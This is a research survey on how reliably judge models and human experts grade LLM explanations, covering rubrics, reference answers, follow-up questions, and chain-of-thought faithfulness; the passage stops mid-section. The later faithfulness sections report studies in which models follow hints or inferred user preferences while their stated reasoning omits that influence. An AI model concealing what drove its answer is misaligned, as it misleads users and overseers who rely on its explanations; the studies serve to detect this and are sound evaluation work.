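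In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025) tested whether models notice when a true reason does not explain a true assertion. They collected 3,008 questions from school textbooks and exams, each with an assertion and a proposed reason. Both statements are true in 1,895 of the questions, but in 718 of those the reason does not explain the assertion. In one of the 718, the assertion is that the cerebellum coordinates movement and posture, and the proposed reason is that the medulla controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting.

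Liu and colleagues tested 21 open models. The table shows the results for five of them on pairs in which both statements are true.

| Model | Non-explanations accepted | Real explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 88% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64% | 7% |

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of these, rejected almost everything. Larger models were better overall but tended to accept explanations they should have rejected. Size alone does not explain the differences, since Gemma accepted far more non-explanations than models more than twice its size.

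Liu and colleagues conclude that models mistake similar wording for explanation. The non-explanations that Qwen3 14B wrongly accepted were more similar to their assertions than the ones it correctly rejected, with average similarity scores of 0.580 and 0.547. However, that gap is less than half the spread within each group, and real explanations also tend to share words with what they explain. Similar wording probably contributes, but these figures can't show that it is the main cause. The study also doesn't cover the strongest current models.

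People make a similar mistake. Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good explanation or a circular one. Some versions also included irrelevant information about the brain. Non-experts, including students in a neuroscience course, found explanations more satisfying with this information, especially when the explanations were circular. Neuroscience experts did not find the explanations more satisfying when the information was included.

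Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) replicated the finding and found that adding pictures of brains made no further difference. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found a similar effect in other sciences when an explanation included irrelevant details from a more fundamental field, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology.

Answer B could benefit in the same way. "Avoid it, because the two interact; the cytochrome P450 enzymes process many common drugs" sounds more expert than the original, and the added statement is true, but it still doesn't say what grapefruit juice does. The experts in the 2008 study resisted this effect, which suggests that a grader who knows pharmacology well would be harder to impress. However, these studies measured how satisfying people found an explanation, not what mark they would give it.

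### Good explanations that graders reject

A grader could avoid every error described so far by failing every explanation, so how it treats good ones matters just as much. Sun and colleagues also had their graders mark the undamaged official solutions. The models withheld full marks from 3.4% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 9.5% (GPT-6 Astra) of these solutions. The human graders withheld full marks from 16.9%, even though they graded only the easier problems.

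Official solutions are easy to grade because they are tidy and complete. In tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig, models rejected 17% of their own explanations that were meant to be correct, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 42%. Some of those explanations may have been wrong, since nobody checked them.

A correct response can lose credit because it is clumsily written. Seeing Qwen3-8B's reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 catch wrong answers, but it also raised the share of correct answers that Claude declined to accept from 9% to 44%. In these cases Claude only failed to say "certain", which is milder than calling an answer wrong, but an automatic scoring program would treat both the same way.

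Tu and colleagues also disrupted the flow of the reasoning by inserting four true but irrelevant statements at the start of Qwen3-8B's chains, for instance that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. Since 44.8% of the answers were correct, GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones, and DeepSeek-V3.1 at least 97%. When the same statements came at the end, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell less, to 39.2%.

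The facts supporting the answer had not changed, though a judge might reasonably distrust a model that starts discussing the Earth's orbit in an answer about Toyota. A judge this sensitive to presentation would probably also mark down a person who understood the grapefruit interaction but rambled when explaining it.

Wording also matters when an expert expects a particular term. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that reached the right answer on both parts of the question. The candidate analysed a good-faith exception but did not cite the code section that contains it. One examiner considered the missing citation decisive and gave the essay 1 mark. Two others gave it 7 or 8 because the substance was there. Three judge models gave it 5.5 or 6.

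This is a single essay, and whether the first examiner made a mistake depends on what a legal explanation must contain. A citation identifies the rule the court must apply, so it matters more to the reader than the name CYP3A4 does to a patient.

A reference explanation can cause the same error. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark answers to physics questions with the official solution, a deliberately false solution, or none. The official solutions brought the models' marks closer to those of human markers, and the false ones pushed them further away. The models still ranked the answers in much the same order, but they followed the false solutions when awarding marks, so a student who was right where the solution was wrong would probably lose marks.

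A correct reference can also describe only one of several valid routes. Akimitsu's judge could accept an equivalent route, but only if it recognised the equivalence. None of these experiments measured how often a judge fails a valid explanation just because it takes a different route.

### What the two errors do to a score

The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on how many of the explanations are flawed. Suppose a judge passes 20% of flawed explanations and fails 5% of sound ones, roughly as the better models did in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. It grades 1,000 explanations from each of two models, all with correct conclusions.

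| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound explanations | 900 | 500 |
| Flawed explanations | 100 | 500 |
| Sound explanations that the judge passes | 855 | 475 |
| Flawed explanations that the judge passes | 20 | 100 |
| Score | 87.5% | 57.5% |

For the weak model, 100 of the 575 explanations that pass (about one in six) are flawed. For the strong model, unfair rejection is the greater problem, because 45 of the 125 explanations that fail (more than one in three) are sound. A developer who read those failures to find the strong model's weaknesses would spend much of the time on sound explanations.

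The errors also narrow the gap between the models from 40 points to 30. If *q* is the true share of a model's explanations that are sound, this judge gives it a score of 0.95*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), or 0.2 + 0.75*q*. An evaluator who knew both error rates could solve for *q*.

That correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both models, and the experiment by Tu and colleagues suggests that the rates will often differ. When GPT-4o could see the reasoning, it accepted 29% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to general-knowledge questions but 87% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. If judges treat flawed explanations the same way, the model that writes more persuasively will get more credit for its mistakes, and the judge's score will exaggerate how much better it reasons.

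## What makes the grading of explanations more dependable?

An evaluator who can't correct a judge's mistakes afterwards can try to prevent them, usually by splitting the explanation into yes-or-no items, giving the grader a reference explanation, and supplying clearer definitions or graded examples. An evaluator can also ask a follow-up question that a model is unlikely to get right without knowing the mechanism.

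### Yes-or-no items instead of a scale

People who grade language models' answers in clinical studies mostly use rating scales, usually with five points, and rarely use checklists, according to the scoping review *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*. With a rating scale, two graders can agree about everything an explanation contains and still disagree about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4.

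Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, built a benchmark called LEGIT from 24,406 Korean court judgments. A model reads the facts of a case and predicts the court's order. The rubric for its reasoning is a tree of the issues the court had to decide. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued the insurer after a death. To win, they had to show that the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. To decide whether it was external, the court had to determine whether choking or an existing illness had caused it.

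For each issue, the grader answers two yes-or-no questions: does the response address the issue, and does it reach the court's conclusion? The correct order is worth 5 points, addressing the issues is worth 2, and resolving them correctly is worth 3.

Two groups of lawyers independently marked responses to 44 cases containing 300 issues. Their agreement on the total score was 0.87 by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Researchers often recommend an alpha of at least 0.67. The stronger judge models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. Lee and colleagues also had ten judge models give each response a single mark from 0 to 10. The prompt included the full court judgment and described what some of the marks meant. All ten agreed better with one another when they used the issue tree instead.

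Part of this advantage may have little to do with the explanation, because half of the LEGIT score depends on the final order, which graders can compare directly with the court's. The tree also lists the issues the grader should look for, so the comparison can't separate the effect of smaller items from that of more specific ones. The judge models were more lenient than the lawyers and often accepted a similar legal concept in place of the right one.

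*A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a similar improvement in health, where a Google team replaced rating scales with a longer list of yes-or-no questions. Agreement between graders, measured by intraclass correlation, rose significantly, but the full list took people too long. The team then had Gemini select only the questions relevant to each answer. The shorter list kept the higher agreement and took about half as long as the rating scales.

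Gemini's selections matched those of medical experts 77% of the time. That was enough to preserve the agreement between graders, but a filter like this could drop the only question about the mechanism, so evaluators who use one should exempt the mechanism criteria.

Jiang and colleagues report that CheckEval, a method for turning criteria into checklists, raised average agreement among twelve judge models by 0.45. They point out that this is raw agreement, so some of the gain could be luck, because chance agreement is higher with two options than with five. An audit of 21 judge models that they also cite found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance.

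### When splitting makes grading worse

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared five ways of using a language model as a grader by measuring how far its scores were from experts' scores. The simplest method puts the whole rubric in one prompt. Two others split the work. In "criteria decomposition", a model breaks a general rubric into subcriteria and a program sets their weights. In the "list-of-items" method, the grader checks an existing list of criteria one at a time. Of the remaining two methods, one has a model rewrite the rubric and the other has a program tune the prompt.

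The table shows some of the average errors as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

| Responses | How the criteria were split | Judge | Whole rubric in one prompt | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Subcriteria written by a model | GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| School essays | Subcriteria written by a model | GPT-4o | 11.9% | 15.5% |
| Replies to harmful requests | Subcriteria written by a model | GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 23.5% |
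| Answers to biology questions | Experts' list, one item at a time | GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Answers to biology questions | Experts' list, one item at a time | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default and report that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. But they were comparing against older or smaller judge models that also used a single prompt, so the reduction reflects a better judge, not the benefit of keeping the rubric in one prompt. The table is better evidence on splitting the rubric because the judge is the same within each row.

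The results conflict with LEGIT less than they seem to, because Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of rubric by how well judges agreed with one another, while Dev and colleagues measured error against experts. The tasks also differ. The experts gave each essay a single overall mark, so adding up separate marks for its parts may not reproduce their judgement. For the harmful requests, the correct score was the number of people out of three who thought the model had complied, and subcriteria are even less suited to calculating that.

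Grading the answers to the biology questions comes closest to grading a mechanism, because experts listed 1 to 22 items that the answer to each question should contain. Both methods used that list, so the comparison shows only whether a judge should check the items together or separately. Separate checks clearly helped Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weak judge. They may have made no difference for GPT-4.1, since the confidence intervals overlap widely.

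Who writes the items also matters. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked judge models to pick the better response in each of 1,147 pairs. Many pairs were designed to mislead, with the worse response being longer or better formatted. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly 38.8% of the time without a rubric, 57.8% with yes-or-no items it wrote itself, and 84.9% with items written by people. All seven judges in this comparison were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human-written items than with their own.

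Rubrics written by models can leave out what a human would require. In one example, a user asks for a program that converts every possible SQL database query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The human rubric requires the response to admit that covering every case is unrealistic. The model's rubric instead requires particular software libraries and is written as if the task were possible, so it rewards a response that falsely claims to handle everything. Similarly, a model's rubric for the grapefruit question might include the enzyme's name and the symptoms of muscle damage but leave out the link between them.

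Good rubric items do not prevent every error. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a judge noted that a response lacked the complete code that the rubric required, then preferred it anyway because it explained the problem better. The judge can't override the rubric in this way if a program adds up the marks.

The evidence for splitting a criterion into smaller ones is strongest when an expert can list specific facts or links that a good explanation must contain. Splitting a vague quality such as "depth of reasoning" into smaller vague qualities is unlikely to help.

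### A reference explanation for the grader

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, tested how much seeing an expert's reasoning helps a judge model grade explanations. Their benchmark, MedThink-Bench, contains 500 difficult medical questions, and a team of ten medical experts wrote step-by-step reasoning for each one. Twelve models answered the questions. Experts scored the models' explanations, and the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored them both with and without the experts' reasoning.

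| | Judge without the reference | Judge with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with experts' scores, by model graded | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Correlation with experts' ranking of the models (Kendall's tau) | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Average scores of the twelve models | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.48 to 0.77 |

Without the reference, the judge gave all the models similarly high scores, whereas the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

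Jiang and colleagues call these correlations promising rather than settled, because scores can correlate without agreeing. A judge that scored every explanation 0.2 points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. The judge's averages with the reference are close to the experts', so it does not seem to have that bias here. But graders can match on average and still differ on individual explanations, so a kappa for each reasoning step would be stronger evidence.

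The judge took about 52 minutes and cost about 80 cents, while the experts took almost 62 hours. The comparison leaves out the time the experts spent writing the reasoning, which they only had to do once.

A reference does not make up for a very weak judge. Zhou and colleagues had ten judges grade the same model's explanations with the reference. The larger judges gave average scores of 0.52 to 0.55, while three small Llama models gave 0.70 to 0.89. Rewording the instructions changed the scores much less, and the averages for five versions ranged from 0.54 to 0.57.

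The main risk is that a judge treats the reference as the only acceptable explanation. Lee and colleagues ran into this problem when they considered scoring legal citations. They found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions that stated the same rule about transferring property to avoid paying creditors, but any one judgment cited only one or two of them. A response that cited one of the others would have lost marks for a good citation, so they left citations out of the score.

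The researchers could not leave out the issues, so they instructed the lawyers to accept any argument legally equivalent to the one in the tree. Judge models also have to decide what counts as equivalent, and they were too lenient. Loosening the match to protect valid alternatives therefore lets in more bad explanations, while tightening it keeps more of them out but rejects more valid alternatives.

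A rubric can avoid some of this by including only the links that every correct explanation needs. A reference explanation for the grapefruit question might mention that furanocoumarins bind permanently to the enzyme. An answer that leaves this out can still explain why the drug level rises, so the detail belongs in the reference as background, not in the criteria. If a conclusion has two quite different routes, as often happens in mathematics, the rubric's author can write a reference for each and let a response earn the points by either one.

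### Definitions and worked examples

Beesetty's judge agreed much better with native speakers once it had their instructions, which both changed the definition and added an example. Two other studies help to separate the effects of these two changes.

In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four physics instructors and GPT-4o mark handwritten exam answers. Students had to work out when, where and how fast a stone thrown from a library roof would land. For the first ten answers, the graders scored six skills from 0 to 3, each over the whole solution. The instructors then rewrote the rubric as a checklist that tied points to particular steps in each part of the problem, and the graders all marked ten new answers.

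The instructors' intraclass correlation rose from 0.88 to 0.94. These figures are for the average of four graders and imply roughly 0.65 and 0.80 for a single grader. The improvement was much larger for middling answers, from 0.28 to 0.89, but the 0.28 comes from only three answers. The result is encouraging, but it is not a precise estimate of what a checklist adds, because the two rubrics were also used on different students' work and the instructors had had more practice by the second round.

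Even with the checklist, the instructors agreed less about how well students did the algebra and calculations (0.60) than about their physics knowledge (0.93). Adding GPT-4o as a fifth grader lowered agreement on calculations to between 0.43 and 0.46. A long calculation gives graders more places to disagree about whether a slip matters.

In the second round, Tang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with one marked example in its prompt, an answer that had earned full credit, and its grading got worse. For middling answers, its agreement with the instructors fell from a range of 0.77 to 0.90 to a range of −0.09 to 0.14, depending on a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The instructors gave one student an average of 14.5 out of 20, while GPT-4o gave the same answer an average of 9 to 13 without the example and 3 to 6 with it. The example raised another student's mark from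 about 8 to about 14, further from the instructors' 6.75.

A set of example answers is more useful to a grader if it includes some that barely pass and some that barely fail, because a perfect answer doesn't show how to award partial credit.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash apply yes-or-no criteria to university students' answers to chemistry questions, and compared its verdicts with those of human graders. Adding five marked examples, chosen to balance passes and fails, raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% on 819 decisions. The examples corrected 54 decisions but introduced errors in 32 others.

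On a separate set of chatbot conversations, marked examples helped two judge models slightly and hurt a third. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each version only once, so these small differences may be due to chance. An older, much smaller model reached 86.8% on the chemistry answers after training on other answers that people had graded. An evaluator who plans to reuse the same few questions many times may therefore do better by training a grader than by adding examples to a prompt.

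The most useful examples for a mechanism criterion are probably near misses. A grader who sees why answers B and D fail learns more about the criterion than one who sees only answer C.

### Follow-up questions as a test

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but it can't do the same for an explanation of a drug interaction. It can, however, check a model's prediction about a new situation. If the correct prediction depends on the mechanism, an evaluator can ask for it and grade the reply as simply as a final answer.

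The grapefruit question shows how much depends on choosing the right follow-up. The table compares what each explanation predicts with what researchers have found.

| Follow-up | C: the enzyme breaks the drug down | D: acid dissolves the tablet | E: blocking the enzyme weakens the drug | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the juice do to the level of pravastatin? | Little change | Rises | Little change | Little or no change |
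| What if the patient takes simvastatin 24 hours after the last glass? | Level rises if the enzyme is still blocked | No change | Weaker effect if the enzyme is still blocked | Exposure about doubles |
| What if the patient takes simvastatin with an antifungal that strongly blocks CYP3A4? | Level rises | No change | Weaker effect | Exposure rises |

The pravastatin question reveals the flaw in D but not in E, because E also attributes the interaction to CYP3A4, which hardly affects pravastatin. The antifungal question reveals the flaws in both. The timing question is a less fair test of C, since a model can understand the mechanism without knowing how long the enzyme stays blocked.

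A model could guess the answers. If it chooses at random among "rises", "falls" and "stays the same", it has a one in three chance on each question and a one in 27 chance of getting all three right. It could also remember the answers, since facts about common drugs are easy to find. Asking about an invented drug avoids this second problem: "Suppose a new drug does nothing until CYP3A4 converts it into its active form. What would grapefruit juice do to its effect?" The juice would weaken the effect, so a model that has only memorised that grapefruit juice makes drugs stronger would get the question wrong.

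Several medical benchmarks use the same idea. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, which consists of 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases. The cases in each pair differ in one clinical detail that changes the correct diagnosis. A model that understands why the detail matters should change its answer, but models often kept the diagnosis from the original case.

The Script Concordance Test, which medical educators developed for people, presents a possible diagnosis and a new finding and asks how much more or less likely the finding makes the diagnosis. Answers are scored against those of an expert panel. Jiang and colleagues report that ten models did substantially worse on 750 of these items than on ordinary multiple-choice exams. The models tended to choose the largest possible change and rarely answered that a finding made no difference.

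These benchmarks show that follow-ups can reveal weaknesses that ordinary questions miss. They do not show how often a model's explanation passes a rubric but the model then fails a follow-up about it. An evaluator would need to know this before replacing either method with the other. Follow-ups also have to require the model to explain the mechanism, and those in IMProofBench did not always do so.

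### A trial run for the criteria

An evaluator can test whether a set of mechanism criteria works before relying on it. The following procedure combines the methods of the studies above.

1. Collect about 200 responses from several models, including plenty of middling ones, since clearly good and clearly bad answers make graders look more reliable than they are.
2. Have an expert who did not write the rubric check the reference explanation and the criteria.
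3. Have two experts mark every response independently, without seeing the judge model's marks, and have a third settle their disagreements.
4. Add responses with planted errors, such as versions of B, D and E, along with sound explanations in different styles. Don't tell the graders which are which.
5. Run the judge model on everything. For each criterion, report kappa between the two experts and between the judge and the settled marks, as well as the share of planted errors that the judge passed and the share of sound explanations that it failed.
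6. Rewrite or drop the criteria that fail, and test the new versions on fresh responses.

Step 2 is easy to skip. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a test of prescribing advice for kidney disease, one investigator wrote the criteria, cases and correct answers and was also the main grader. The second grader used the same answers. The paper acknowledges that the graders' agreement shows only that two people can apply the rubric consistently, not that the rubric is right.

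Step 3 does not require a third opinion on every small difference. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two experts scored 360 responses on a scale from 0 to 24 and differed on 125 of them, mostly by a point or two. A third expert decided only the 18 largest disagreements. On a yes-or-no criterion, no disagreement is small, so the third expert should review every one.

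The experts' time is the main expense, but it can be modest. The seven lawyers who marked LEGIT's 300 issues twice needed just under 13 hours in total, which cost roughly $2,400 at about $187 an hour.

The right repair depends on which of the two kappas in step 5 is low. If the experts disagree with each other, the criterion is probably ambiguous and needs rewriting. For example, they might disagree about whether "the juice stops your body from processing the drug" meets an item that mentions an enzyme. If the experts agree with each other but the judge disagrees with them, the evaluator can try a stronger judge or add near misses to its instructions. A criterion that still fails should go to human graders or be removed from the rubric.

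Responses with planted errors need separate figures because kappa depends on how many responses pass. Mixing 50 deliberate failures into the sample would change kappa even if the graders were no better or worse. Planted responses also take less work, because one expert can confirm that the error is real and nobody has to mark the response from scratch.

The precision of the results depends on the sample size. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for the same results on 50 and 200 items. The kappa of 0.53 comes from the earlier example of two graders who agreed on 85% of the responses.

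| Result in the trial | With 50 items | With 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa of 0.53 | 0.24 to 0.83 | 0.38 to 0.68 |
| Judge passes 20% of planted errors | 11% to 33% | 15% to 26% |
| Judge fails 4% of sound explanations | 1% to 13% | 2% to 8% |

With 50 items, a kappa of 0.53 could reflect either poor or excellent agreement. Even with 200 items, an evaluator keeping only criteria with a kappa above 0.6 could not be sure whether this one qualified. Quadrupling the number of items roughly halves the width of the interval. In the RAND experiments, GPT-4.1's average error was 12.0% on 48 biology answers, with an interval of 8.6% to 16.3%, and 13.4% on 235 essays, with a narrower interval of 11.7% to 15.0%.

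These calculations treat the items as independent. The marks for the three links in one explanation are not independent, because a response that gets the first link wrong will often get the others wrong too. Rao and Callison-Burch decline to calculate a significance test for their chemistry result because each student's answer contributed several decisions. If an evaluator pools 200 marks, three from each response, and the marks within a response correlate at 0.5, they carry only about as much information as 100 independent marks. The evaluator should therefore plan for 200 responses rather than 200 marks, and have every response marked on every criterion.

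## Does a good explanation show what the model understands or how it reached its answer?

Suppose a trial run shows that a set of mechanism criteria works, and a model then scores 95% on them over a few hundred questions about drugs. An evaluator might take that score as support for any of three claims:

- The model's responses state correct mechanisms.
- The model can use those mechanisms to answer other questions.
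- Those mechanisms are what led the model to its answers.

The criteria test only what a response states, so a model could earn full marks without understanding its explanation, or without having used it to reach its answer. Answer C attributes the grapefruit interaction to a blocked enzyme. A model could produce that answer by repeating a passage from its training data, and then fail to work out what the juice does to an unfamiliar drug. Another model could understand exactly how the enzyme works but advise against the juice only because the user wrote "I've heard grapefruit is bad with statins", and then add the enzyme as a justification.

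Jiang and colleagues propose a clinical rubric that covers only the reasoning a model expresses. They add that a score is not direct evidence of the model's general competence or of any benefit to patients.

### Explaining a concept and using it

Teachers often accept a good definition as a sign that a pupil understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one, so the definition reveals the misunderstanding. Language models may misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, in which case a correct definition is much weaker evidence of understanding.

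Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions a *keystone* if any person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets the concept wrong elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly looked like real settlements.

To look for such cases, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly.

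| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% to 33% |
| Write an example that meets given constraints | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% | 29% to 52% |

GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, said that the word did not rhyme.

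Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write examples and counterexamples of a concept, then judge their own work in a separate request. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall, with rates of 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. Some of the failures therefore came from applying a concept inconsistently rather than from a stable but mistaken idea of it.

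*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, raises two main objections, one of which is about the reported error rates. Mancoridis and colleagues report a 55% error rate for deciding whether an example fits, having doubled the raw rate so that random guessing would score 100%. The post calls this confusing, with some justification, but it also halves the other two error rates, which the paper apparently did not double.

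The more serious objection is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Students also memorise definitions that they can't apply, so some gap between defining and using is normal. The post's author guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. These illustrate the problem but don't measure how much more common it is in models. They also answer the objection that a single definition is too easy a test. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with the concept, its performance on further examples improved only modestly.

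These models are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The study is also only indirect evidence about mechanism criteria, because a definition is the same whatever the question, while a mechanism criterion concerns a particular case. But models can easily memorise explanations of common drug interactions too. Even a model that derives an explanation may fail to do so again when the question changes slightly, as in Akimitsu's economics problems. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can use a mechanism has to test that separately, for example with follow-up questions.

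### Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

Finding out what led a model to its answer is harder, because nobody can read the cause directly from the text. Researchers usually alter the prompt and compare how the answer and the explanation change.

According to Jiang and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features of a prompt could steer a model's answers without the model mentioning them in its explanations. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe a similar result from a 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In that study, reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

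*CRoS* (2026) includes a carefully designed version of the test:

1. Ask the model open-ended questions and keep the ones it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Count the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Calculate the share of those switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

Because the model could answer the questions without help, the hint probably caused any switch to the hinted answer. Open-ended questions also make the model unlikely to reach that answer by chance.

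In the grapefruit example, the user might add, "My pharmacist says a glass a day is fine." Suppose a model that had advised against the juice now approves of it, explaining that muscle damage is rare. If the explanation does not mention the pharmacist, it leaves out what changed the answer.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tried blunt hints such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

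| Model | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Afolabi and colleagues searched for mentions of the hint with a program that looks for certain wording, so they may have missed subtle ones. A model also has some reason to trust a user who says which answer is correct. But a doctor reading one of these explanations would see a medical argument for the wrong option, and two of the three models hardly ever mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it about as often as the others did, so being open about the hint did not make Claude less likely to follow it into error.

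How often a model discloses an influence also depends on how the influence reaches it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them information about the user's preferences. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the prompt indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. The models received the information either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which they had to infer the preference. It appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output.

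Gema and colleagues looked at answers that matched the user's preference and measured how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the preference. All 15 models met this standard less often when they had to infer the preference. They also met it less often when the same wording came through a tool instead of a message, with drops ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

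Some answers could have matched the preference by coincidence, though Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without being told the preference. The rates also depend on the judge. When a second model judged the answers, it found more disclosure in every model, but the main differences remained. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's faithfulness once and apply that rate everywhere.

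A hint test can show that an explanation omitted an influence on the answer, but not that the stated reasons played no part. A model might have based its answer on both the pharmacist's opinion and the rarity of muscle damage. A model that mentions every hint may also still give unfaithful explanations when there is no hint.

### Which steps made a difference?

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the answers depended on the evidence in the explanations. The models had to support each step of their reasoning with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

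Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations were often rationalisations, but the explanations may have cited evidence that supported the answer without being essential to it. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, and the answer is a rare condition called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A doctor who wasn't told about the silver hair would probably reach the same diagnosis from the other findings, even though the hair also supports it. As Jiang and colleagues point out, removing one step at a time can't distinguish a step that did nothing from one that the remaining evidence made redundant.

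Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing evidence helped more often than it harmed, even though it lowered overall accuracy slightly, by 1 to 5 percentage points. They compared the share of removals that corrected a wrong answer with the share that spoiled a right one, and each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct.

This was the only clinical study Jiang and colleagues found that tested faithfulness by removing possible causes. They conclude that faithfulness needs its own experiments rather than another item in a rubric, because graders can use a rubric to check what a response says but not why the model said it.

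Du and colleagues tested directly whether a reader can tell from the text which steps mattered. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, had it finish the solution 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the difference it makes:

importance = chance of reaching the answer after the step − chance before it

In a geometry problem, the model wrote two similar-looking remarks asking whether it had made an error. After the first, its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. After the second, it found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

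Du and colleagues then asked four judge models to rate the importance of each step from the text. The best judge did better than chance but scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed, or a sixth on a separate set of problems. Training judges for the task helped a good deal on solutions with wrong answers but much less on correct ones. This makes it less likely that a better judge could infer from a correct response how the model reached its answer.

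Du and colleagues applied the same method to a hint test. They gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 descriptions of moral conflicts, with and without a cue that the writer was not in the wrong. At least one reasoning step clearly changed the likely answer in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% of responses with it. When given the cue, the model agreed with it 95% of the time. In most cases, then, the cue had largely settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even an explanation that mentioned the cue might not have affected the answer.

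A step with no measured importance can still be logically necessary. If a strong model always works out the same intermediate result correctly, its chance of success is already close to 100% before it writes that result down, so the step adds almost nothing to it. Du and colleagues' measure identifies the steps that changed the model's chance of success, which may not include every step the answer depends on.

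Checking whether a model's answers are correct cannot replace these tests. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistently clear relationship between a measure of unfaithful reasoning and the correctness of answers across models and datasets.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that hint tests depend on the hint misleading the model, which they expect to happen less as models improve. The results for GPT-5 and the 15 open models suggest that the tests still have plenty to detect. But Mayne and colleagues' alternative is useful because it measures what explanations reveal instead of only what they hide.

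Suppose a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. If the explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will decide about a similar patient who differs in, say, age and blood pressure. Mayne and colleagues had five other models make such predictions with and without the explanation, and calculated how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

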